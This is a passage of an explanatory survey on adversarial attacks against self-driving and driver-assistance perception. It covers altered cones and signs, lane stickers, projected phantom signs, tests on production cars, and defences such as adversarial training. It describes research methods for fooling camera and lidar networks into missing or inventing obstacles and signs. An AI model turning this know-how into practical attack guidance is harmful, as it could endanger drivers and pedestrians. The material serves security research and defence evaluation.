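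Combining camera and lidar to detect obstacles is a common safeguard against attacks, on the assumption that nobody can fool both at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged this assumption with a traffic cone one metre tall. The researchers changed the cone's shape, which affects both sensors, because lidar hardly registers the colour changes that stickers make.

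The search moves points on the cone's surface by up to 2 centimetres along each axis, so the finished cone looks slightly battered. It then simulates the resulting camera image and laser echoes. Driving software sorts the echoes into a grid of cells, and because a point is either in a cell or not, this step gives the search no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation.

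The researchers inserted the cone, a bench and a child's toy car into 100 recorded road scenes each, and counted a success only if both the camera network and the lidar network missed the object. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time for each object, and every time for the cone. Random dents of similar size worked only 8% of the time. In the SVL simulator, Apollo drove towards the altered cone at 30 kilometres per hour and hit it in all 100 runs, but it stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. The networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker had no detections to follow.

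Apollo uses fixed rules to combine the separate results of its camera and lidar networks. Cao and colleagues did not test systems in which a single network combines the sensor data. They suggested that adding radar might make the attack harder. In 2026, *SoK* still described attacks on combined sensors as an "emerging threat" in its title.

### What a simulator leaves out

In a simulator, researchers can crash a car into an altered cone 100 times, then repeat the test with an ordinary cone and everything else unchanged, which nobody could do with a real car. Comparing the results can show that the altered shape caused the crashes. But a simulator includes only the parts of the car and the road that somebody has modelled.

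The simulation in *Dirty Road Can Attack* had no automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented the collisions. Sato and colleagues therefore installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry, left the car's emergency braking on, and drove at about 28 miles per hour past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The collision warning sounded in only five of the trials, on average less than half a second before impact, and the researchers never saw the emergency brakes engage. They simulated the attack by feeding errors recorded in the simulator directly into the lane-detection output, with no patch on the road. They had tested a printed patch separately, on a paper road at one-twelfth scale.

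Cao and colleagues also tested the attack in separate physical experiments, but never on a complete self-driving car. Both sensors missed a printed miniature of the cone at 18 of 20 positions, and a real car's lidar missed a full-size altered cube in 107 of 108 frames.

Wang and colleagues handled the camera more carefully by measuring detection rates outdoors, but their software deleted each detection independently. On a real road, missed detections tend to come in runs, so six in a row would be more likely than in their simulation, even at the same average rate. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a test platform that links simulated scenes to physical vehicles and is meant to narrow such gaps.

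### Driving systems trained end to end

Many newer research systems use a single network, or several trained together, to turn camera images and other sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. They have no separate sign detector and tracker. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three such systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from a public competition in the CARLA simulator, without changing their code. The attacker had the weights of the image network but no access to the other parts.

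Patches on the road made all three cars stop where they should have kept going, but steering them off course was harder. The patches made the networks of TCP and NEAT plan the wrong path, yet the cars stayed in their lanes. Both systems steer towards the next GPS waypoint if the planned path points too far from it. When the researchers switched this rule off, the attack worked on TCP but still failed on NEAT, probably because of the controller that converts the path into steering commands. So a design without a tracker can still limit the effect of the network's mistakes.

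All three systems date from 2021 or 2022, and the tests used two locations in one simulated town. Simulated daylight also bleached the patch's colours, so Wong and colleagues had to turn off CARLA's lighting effects on it, whereas a printed patch would be exposed to real sunlight.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the camera signal instead of placing anything on the road. They tested two driving systems that combine cameras and lidar, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.8 for running a stop sign or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74.24 to 1.47, although the lidar still worked.

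Weaker attacks gave erratic results. One kind of simulated electromagnetic interference left Transfuser's score at 100 when applied to every fourth frame, but cut the score to 21.6 when applied to every eleventh. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than on the undisturbed run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. With only one route tested, it is hard to separate an attack's effect from chance differences in timing.

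*Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded driving logs to test patches on planners that generate possible paths and score them. On one log, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four models. Averaged over all the logs, patches had little effect on one of the models, GTRS-Dense. They lowered its driving score by at most 3.3%, and its collision rate was no higher than 3.7%. Even a random pattern had a 100% success rate against one model on the single log, but it didn't change how often that model's planned path led to a collision.

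## Tests on production cars

Researchers can inspect and change an open-source driving system, but with a production car they often see little more than an icon on the dashboard. So in most of these tests, they computed a pattern on a surrogate model, printed it, drove past it and watched what the car displayed.

### Altered speed limit signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) was the first report of fooling a commercial sign reader with computed patterns. The group worked in the automotive security unit of the company Harman and used the method that Sitawarin's group had used for its false signs. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised no others, and computed versions that a classifier would read as a different limit. They also penalised colour in the perturbation, so that it came out in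 shades of grey and could pass for wear or sun damage.

The researchers expected fewer than 5% of these signs to work on a car whose software they had never seen, and didn't want to print hundreds of full-size signs to find the few that worked. So they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and up to 45 degrees to the side, and ran the photos through a second classifier that had not been used to compute the signs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the positions from which it read the ordinary sign correctly. The researchers chose a final set from these by hand and printed it.

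They put the printed signs and ordinary ones around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour. They recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

That 40% is the yield after two rounds of selection, so a typical altered sign would do much worse. The figure also depends on what counts as success. Some signs unexpectedly froze the sign reader for about a minute, and Morgulis and colleagues counted these as successes. If the car showed nothing, they counted a failure, because ignoring a strange sign is reasonable. In a hiding attack, showing nothing would count as a success.

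The best-known test on a production car is in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Researchers at the security company had computed four stickers that made their own webcam classifier misread a 35 mph sign. They tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras, a Model S and a Model X, and the attack worked almost immediately. They then removed stickers to see when it would stop working. A two-inch piece of black electrical tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3, which anyone could add without computing anything, still made the car display 85.

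On some of these Teslas, the driver could double-tap the cruise control lever to set the speed to the limit on the display, and the car then began to accelerate towards 85 mph. McAfee found this only with the first version of the feature, and McAfee's driver braked well before the car reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph. But Stumpf's (2020) *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* notes that the video stops when the car reaches 50 mph, and that the cruise control still kept its distance from the car in front, so the tape couldn't make the Tesla ram into traffic.

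Mobileye dismissed the findings. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, the company said that a person could also misread the altered sign as 85, and that it had designed this system to support human drivers. It added that self-driving cars would check the camera against other data, such as maps. The first point is partly fair, because the tape does make the 3 look more like an 8. But according to McAfee, many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration. A driver who did misread it would probably still know not to drive at 85 on a 35 mph road.

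The tape did not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, though McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and in early 2020 its newest models did not seem to read signs, although a 2023 Tesla Model 3 does. MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla acknowledged the problem but said it would not fix it on the old hardware. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable. Up to 5.7 million vehicles from all manufacturers may have had the same Mobileye chip, but he found no evidence that anyone had repeated the test on other brands. McAfee itself did not consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists (Fortune, 2020).

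Reporters also exaggerated earlier work. Eykholt's group had only run photos and phone videos of its 2017 stop sign stickers through a classifier, but CBS News and MIT Technology Review both wrote that the stickers had fooled a self-driving car.

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind tracker hijacking, tried to hide speed limits from cars with patterns computed on the detector YOLO v5. When they filmed the signs from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h, the hiding attack fooled that detector in 96.48% of frames. They then drove a new 2021 car, whose make they don't name, past 40 km/h signs. The car displayed the limit after passing an ordinary sign, but didn't display 40 after passing a sign with the hiding attack or one with a pattern designed to cause any wrong reading. Wang and colleagues later confirmed with them that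 they had tried each attack only once.

### Lane stickers and phantom signs

Researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, had much better access to their target because they had broken into a Tesla's Autopilot computer. They could feed it their own images and read the networks' outputs. Their *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on the car's wipers and lane recognition.

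The car used a network to decide from camera images whether it was raining. The researchers started with 50 random noise patterns, scored each one on the car's computer, and repeatedly moved them towards the best patterns found so far. This search, which doesn't need the network's gradient, raised the rain score of a picture taken in dry weather from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started. The wipers also started when a television in front of the car showed an image with a stone-like or water-like texture. Tesla replied that drivers don't encounter televisions directly in front of the windscreen.

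Making a lane line disappear was harder and took patches so conspicuous that the researchers thought a driver would certainly notice them. Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines. A network that can recognise a badly worn line might also mistake a few marks for one, so the researchers put small stickers on the road at a junction. The car, which was steering itself, treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and steered into the oncoming lane.

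Tesla answered that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Morgulis and colleagues noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the fake lane in real driving conditions.

An attacker can also show a car a *phantom*, an ordinary picture of a sign where none exists, which doesn't require a computed pattern. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers used a projector mounted on a drone to project a 90 km/h sign near a Renault Captur on a city road with a 30 km/h limit. The car's driver-assistance camera, a Mobileye 630 PRO, displayed 90. The researchers also projected speed limits that no real sign shows. The camera did not recognize most of them, but it read 69 as 60, 71 as 70, and both 180 and 190 as 110. This suggests that it picks the closest match from a list of real limits.

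In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) made phantoms much briefer by inserting a few frames of a road sign into the video on a digital billboard. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a Tesla on Autopilot stopping in the middle of the road for a stop sign shown this way. The phantom had to appear for only 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla and 0.125 seconds to fool a Mobileye system, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises a *Wired* article about the study. A driver could easily miss something so brief, and it leaves no evidence on the road.

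*bAdvertisement* puts phantoms into printed advertisements instead. The paper reports that the Mobileye 630 PRO ignored a sign's colour and surroundings, so an attacker could change part of an advertisement until the camera read it as a road sign. It also shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light, with no attacker involved.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

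Each of these tests used its own attack on one or two systems, so it is hard to tell how common the weakness is. Wang and colleagues tested several attacks on several cars under the same conditions and presented the results at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They concentrated on hiding attacks because these can make sign recognition useless.

They rebuilt three published attacks because none of the original groups had released its code. These were the RP2 stickers that Eykholt's group designed for detectors, the stickers from Zhao's group, and the 2022 attack from *Fooling the Eyes*. On the detectors they were designed for, two of the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the original papers reported. The rebuilt attack from Zhao's group worked better, with a success rate of 84.5% compared with the reported 60.5%.

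For the tests on cars, the researchers computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. This gave them 12 altered signs.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they tested. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both. Three attacks, two surrogate models and five pairs of car and sign made 30 combinations.

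The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour, the speed limit there, on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They started about 50 metres from the sign and repeated each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it or a speed limit sign on passing it, because that is when a driver needs the information.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against C2's stop sign recognition. One of these used RP2 stickers computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used the Zhao group's stickers computed on YOLO v5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for the same attacks against detectors that the attackers had not used to compute them.

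| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao group's stickers | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 attack | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack that transferred best between research models failed on every car, including any similar to the 2021 car it had reportedly fooled. Transfer rates between open-source detectors seem to be a poor predictor of success against a commercial one. The overall averages are not directly comparable, because the original papers counted single frames and Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches. The 6.67% average comes from two successes in six attacks on C2's stop sign recognition and none in the 24 other attacks.

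Three runs per combination is not many. An attack that works on half of all approaches would fail all three runs one time in eight. But it would give mixed results three times in four, and none of the 30 combinations did, so probably few of them had middling success rates.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because they counted all sales by all five brands but tested only one model each from four of them.

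### Cars that remember a sign

While testing C2, the researchers noticed that once the car had detected a stop sign, it kept displaying the sign until it had driven past. To find out how long the cars could keep a sign in memory, they parked each one, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after a minute. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot where the sign had been, and C2's stop sign icon disappeared there. C1 lost its stop sign within 20 seconds. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for three seconds at most, so the other three cars must have used a different mechanism. Wang and colleagues call it *spatial memorization*, because the car keeps the sign until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes.

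This memory makes hiding attacks harder, because they fail if the car detects the real sign even once on its approach. It makes appearing attacks easier, because the car stores the fake sign after a single false detection.

The effect is less clear for attacks that make a car read one sign as another, such as McAfee's tape. The car displays the speed limit from its last reading before the sign if new readings replace the one in memory, and from its first reading if they don't. Wang and colleagues left this question for later work.

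### From single frames to a whole approach

The researchers turned this reasoning into two formulas for system-level success. Let *d* be the distance from which the car can detect an ordinary sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign. In that time the car travels *vt* metres, so the approach contains

*m* = *d*/(*vt*)

stretches of road, in each of which the car could memorise the sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch. If its chance of success in stretch *j* is *f*ⱼ, and the stretches are independent, its chance of succeeding over the whole approach is

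*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

Researchers usually measure success over fixed ranges of distance, such as 5 to 10 metres, rather than over stretches of length *vt*. Suppose they divide the approach into *n* equal ranges, with a success rate of *f*ᵢ in range *i*. Each range contains *m*/*n* stretches, so its success rate is multiplied in *m*/*n* times:

SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*m*/*n*), over all *n* ranges

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. If its success rate in range *i* is *g*ᵢ, its failure rate there is 1 − *g*ᵢ, and its chance of succeeding at least once is

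SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *g*ᵢ)^(*m*/*n*), over all *n* ranges

Suppose an approach has five stretches and an attack works half the time in each. A hiding attack would succeed over the whole approach 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵), and an appearing attack would succeed 96.9% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Counting single frames would give 50% for both.

As long as the approach contains at least one full stretch (*m* ≥ 1), SysHA can't be higher than the average success rate *A* over the ranges. To see why, let *G* be the geometric mean of the rates, which is the *n*th root of their product. SysHA is then *G*ᵐ. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power of at least 1 never makes it larger, so

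*G*ᵐ ≤ *G* ≤ *A*

The same argument applies to the failure rates of an appearing attack. The chance of failing over the whole approach is at most the average failure rate, so SysAA is at least the attack's average success rate. If *m* were less than 1, the car would pass even an ordinary sign before it had time to memorise it, and neither formula would make sense.

Wang and colleagues used the formulas to reassess the three hiding attacks. They printed each attack, measured how often it worked on the detector it was designed for, and averaged SysHA over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour and memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second.

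| Attack and detector | Average over distance ranges | Lowest rate in any range | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 stickers, YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| Zhao group's stickers, YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak at just one range of distances, because a car with spatial memory can remember a sign it detected earlier. The 2022 attack worked in 88.9% of frames within five metres, but such a car would almost certainly have memorised the sign when it was between 20 and 15 metres away.

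The formulas can also reverse a comparison. When the researchers counted single frames, the Zhao group's hiding attack worked about three times as often as its appearing attack. At the system level, the appearing attack had the higher success rate, with a SysAA of 87.6% against a SysHA of 45.1%. On six detectors not used to compute the attacks, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%. The nested pattern that Zhao's group developed for appearing attacks raised the frame-level success rate by 22 percentage points, but it was nearly superfluous at the system level, where SysAA was already 98.2% without it.

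These numbers are rough, because the formulas depend on assumptions that are hard to check on a closed system. The cars could memorise a sign in one second, but they may need less time. At 30 miles per hour, SysHA for the RP2 stickers is about 15% if memorising takes a second and about 2% if it takes half a second. The formulas also treat the share of frames in which an attack works as its chance of working throughout a stretch. If a car had to detect a sign in nearly every frame of a stretch to memorise it, an attack that hid the sign in half the frames could succeed almost every time.

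The stretches aren't independent either, since the car passes the same printed pattern in the same light. In the extreme case, a pattern might work on every stretch in half of all approaches and on none in the other half. Hiding and appearing attacks would then both succeed 50% of the time, instead of 3.1% and 96.9%.

SysHA may also be too strict a test of attacks on cars that brake by themselves. The Zhao group's stickers hid the sign in over 99% of frames beyond 15 metres and were least effective at 5 to 10 metres. If the car first detects the sign at seven metres, the attack counts as a failure under SysHA, even though a car at 30 miles per hour can no longer stop in time.

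### How much the memory explains

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on real cars. But it can't explain why all six attacks on C1 failed, because C1 had no such memory. If memorization were the main reason, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool, yet the only car that any attack fooled was C2, which did have the memory.

A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns didn't transfer to the cars' detectors. If C1's detector recognised the altered stop signs in nearly every frame, it didn't need a memory. The same may be true of C3 and C4. The dashboard doesn't show the detector's output for each frame, so it can't settle this. It would help to show each altered sign to a parked car for a second at a time and measure how often the car detects it.

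The cars' navigation maps can't have caused the failures, because the signs stood on the roof of a car park and weren't on any map.

However, the low speed probably made hiding attacks harder. If an attack has a 90% chance of success in each second, and the car can detect the sign from 30 metres away, the SysHA formula predicts success on 79% of approaches at 30 miles per hour but only 24% at 5, because the slower car has six times as long to detect the sign. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have been successes at normal road speeds.

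It also makes the two successes against C2 more impressive. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes over 13 seconds to cover 30 metres. To have a 50% chance of succeeding three times in a row, an attack would need to hide the sign in about 98% of one-second stretches. C2 must have missed these stop signs almost all the time. The researchers didn't test stop signs with random stickers, though, so it isn't clear whether the computed patterns mattered or whether C2 would miss any stop sign that looks odd enough. They suggest the manufacturer may have made the detector cautious to avoid false alarms.

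Rebuilding the attacks introduced another uncertainty. In the 2023 simulator study, by several of the same researchers, YOLO v3 still detected a sign carrying the Zhao group's attack in most frames at 15 to 20 metres. It detected the sign in less than 1% of frames at that distance with the version they built for the later study. Versions of the same published attack can evidently differ this much, so a rebuilt attack may fail on a car where the original would have worked.

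### False signs on two more cars

The formulas predict that appearing attacks will work much better than hiding attacks on cars with spatial memory. There was little evidence from production cars to test this prediction. Wang and colleagues list one earlier study, from 2024, that tried a computed appearing attack on a single Tesla model.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) reported a 97% success rate on two commercial cars. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study. Their attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image generator and adjusts the picture until YOLO v5 mistakes it for a particular road sign. A second term in the loss function uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to keep out giveaways such as the word "STOP".

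A DiffSign picture is meant to look like a logo or street art. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that one showed a real sign, and 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% to 14% for the older patterns. It is therefore less suspicious than they are, but most people still thought it looked out of place.

Ma and colleagues put the printed pictures either straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each setting on a sunny afternoon, while an observer in the back seat checked the displays. One picture was meant to make one car display a 5 km/h limit, and another to make the other car display a "Children Crossing" sign. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure the previous sign had cleared from its memory, so that a single false detection could not count as several successes.

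The speed limit picture worked in an average of 84% of frames against Faster R-CNN, which Ma and colleagues had not used to compute the picture. If it worked equally well in each stretch on a commercial car, the formulas would give a success rate of just over 97% with only two stretches.

That makes the result consistent with the theory, but only a weak test of it. A picture that fools a detector in most frames should work on a car whether or not the car has a memory. A better test would be whether a pattern that rarely fools the detector in single frames can still put a false sign on the display. The phantom signs from 2020 come closer to such a test, since they fooled a Tesla and a Mobileye system in less than half a second, but nobody had yet tested those systems for spatial memory.

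The older appearing patterns would also have been suitable, but Ma and colleagues don't report trying them on the two cars. They tried them in simulated driving, where the car stopped for the DiffSign picture in every run and never stopped for the older ones. The detector recognised the Zhao group's pattern only at short range, which left the car too little time to react. A car with spatial memory can show a false stop sign on its dashboard after one late detection, but it may already be too close to brake.

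## Tests of defences

Poor transfer probably protected most of the production cars, but it is little help against an attacker who finds a better surrogate model. Researchers who propose defences usually assume a stronger, white-box attacker who also knows how the defence works. But they have mostly tested these defences on image files with small pixel changes, so even good results may not carry over to a sign with stickers on it.

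### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for the weights *θ* that give the lowest average loss on the training images. In *adversarial training*, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it in 2017, the network has to keep its loss low after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

minimise over *θ*: E[max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to find the allowed perturbation *δ* that raises the loss most. The minimum outside is the defender's. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where no pixel value could move by more than 8 out of 255, the procedure ran as follows:

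1. Take a batch of training images and shift each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Attack each image with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Move on to the next batch. When an image comes round again, attack it afresh, because the weights have changed.

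The third step treats the perturbations as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that the step still lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

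Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so running seven attack steps before each weight update multiplies the computation for training by about eight. The network also has to be larger. Some small networks that learned well from ordinary images learned nothing from PGD examples and gave every image the same label.

Adversarial training on one-step examples took less computation but failed when the allowed change was large. The network learned to recognise the narrow range of patterns that the one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

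Adversarial training also made the network less accurate on unaltered images. The large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In return, the adversarially trained network still classified nearly half of the images correctly under attack. A carmaker might well reject that tradeoff, since its cars pass far more ordinary signs than signs altered to fool a network.

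### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and others had proposed a cheaper defence, *defensive distillation*, which needs only one extra round of training. It changes the last layer of the classifier, which converts the raw score *Z*ᵢ for each label into a probability:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*Z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*Z*ⱼ/*T*), with the sum over all labels *j*

*T* is the *temperature*, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for every training image, say 80% "seven" and 20% "one" for a handwritten digit. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, discards the first network, and runs the second at *T* = 1.

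Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported that a slightly modified standard attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label on 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

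In their longer paper of August 2016, Carlini and Wagner explained why the earlier attacks had failed. A network trained at *T* = 100 learns raw scores about 100 times larger to offset the division by *T*. The average size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. When the network is then run at *T* = 1, the scores are no longer divided by 100. If the correct label leads another by 5 in an ordinary network, the other label is e⁻⁵ times as probable, or 0.7%. If it leads by 500, the factor is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so it gives no direction in which to change the image, and attacks that rely on it fail.

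Distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. Dividing the scores by 100 before computing the gradient was enough to make the L-BFGS search from 2013 work again. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks avoid the problem by using the raw scores, and they reached the chosen label on every image tested. Distillation made attacks slightly harder on CIFAR-10, where the average *L*₂ distance between the original and altered images rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but an alteration of that size is still very small. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after the division, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

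### Obfuscated gradients

Many later defences had the same weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed resistance to white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven defences relied on *obfuscated gradients*, the researchers' term for designs that deprive an attacker of a useful gradient but leave the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

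Some of the defences put a step in front of the network whose output changes only in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the string 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel either flips a digit or does nothing. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence on the forward pass, and on the backward pass replaced this step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. When the defence was JPEG compression, they treated the compression as if it did nothing on the backward pass, because a compressed picture looks much like the original.

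Another defence resized each picture at random and added a random border, so an attacker couldn't know what the network would receive. Its designers thought that attacking all the random choices at once was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, the averaging method behind the 3D-printed turtle, and reduced the network's accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

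PixelDefend uses a generative model to shift each picture towards a more natural-looking one before classification. This takes so many steps that the gradient vanishes, but attackers could again get around this by replacing all the steps on the backward pass.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
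| Rebuilding the picture from clean fragments and similar changes, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept about 50% accuracy in the same test, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker. The encoding's designers had trained the network against an attack too weak to find the examples the network needed to learn from.

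Their own results had contained a warning sign. Their white-box attack left the network with 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%. A white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does less damage must be flawed. It is equally suspicious if one large step beats many small ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search missed, or if an attack that may change the pixels without limit sometimes fails.

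### What counts as a test

Athalye and colleagues concluded from this that researchers should test every defence with an *adaptive attack*, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If the defence changes, it needs a new adaptive attack. However many attacks fail, a defence may still be vulnerable to one that nobody has tried, and a single success refutes the claim that it is secure.

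They also recommend counting an image as a failure for the defence if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the last 50. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on every image, which reduces the accuracy to zero.

Researchers adopted the rule quickly, at least in name. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and broke all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a network without the defence. All but one of the teams that built the defences replied and accepted the result.

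Many of the papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques and usually did better with a simpler attack, such as plain gradient descent on a better-chosen loss. Several of the defences tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. A good approach against these was to pick an ordinary picture of another class and alter the input until the network's internal features matched that picture's, which left little for the detector to detect.

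Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no fixed recipe can replace designing an attack for each defence, because none of their attacks would have broken all thirteen. They did not say that the ideas behind the defences were worthless. They had chosen the papers to illustrate different strategies, without knowing beforehand which defences would fail, so their success against all thirteen is strong evidence that the published tests were too weak.

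### The best accuracy so far

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work and are hard to compare with one another, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) runs the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every model it lists. If adaptive attacks can't be automated, using a fixed set should overrate some defences. To deal with this, RobustBench generally excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that use randomness, and models that run a search while classifying. These exclusions cover most of the tricks that Athalye and colleagues exposed. RobustBench also replaces the AutoAttack figure if somebody finds a stronger attack on a particular model.

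The best-known ranking of defences uses CIFAR-10 and lets a white-box attacker aim for any wrong label by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* gives an early edition of the leaderboard, with entries up to late 2020. The network from Mądry's group had 44.04% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.8% in the original paper, so three years of better attacks had lowered the figure by less than two percentage points. Three other published defences, from 2019 and 2020, scored below 0.3%. The best model reached 65.87%.

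In May 2026, the best model on the list had an accuracy of 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. It dates from 2024, and no model on the list is newer. The list omits a few models that appear on the full leaderboard. An ordinary network on the list scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images from defending a network has therefore fallen from about eight percentage points in 2017 to about one.

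Larger networks account for some of the progress. The table compares pairs of models from the same papers. The first number in each name is the network's depth in layers and the second is its width as a multiple of a standard network's.

| Year | Smaller network | Accuracy under attack | Larger network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28-10 | 63.38% | 70-16 | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 28-10 | 67.31% | 70-16 | 70.69% |
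| 2024 | 82-8 | 71.59% | 94-16 | 73.71% |

The number of weights grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so a 70-16 network has about six times as many as a 28-10 network. This increase in size raised accuracy under attack by about three points. Adding training images helped more: a 70-16 network from 2020 scored 57.14% with the standard images alone and 65.87% with extra ones. The 2021 and 2023 models got similar or better results using pictures from image generators.

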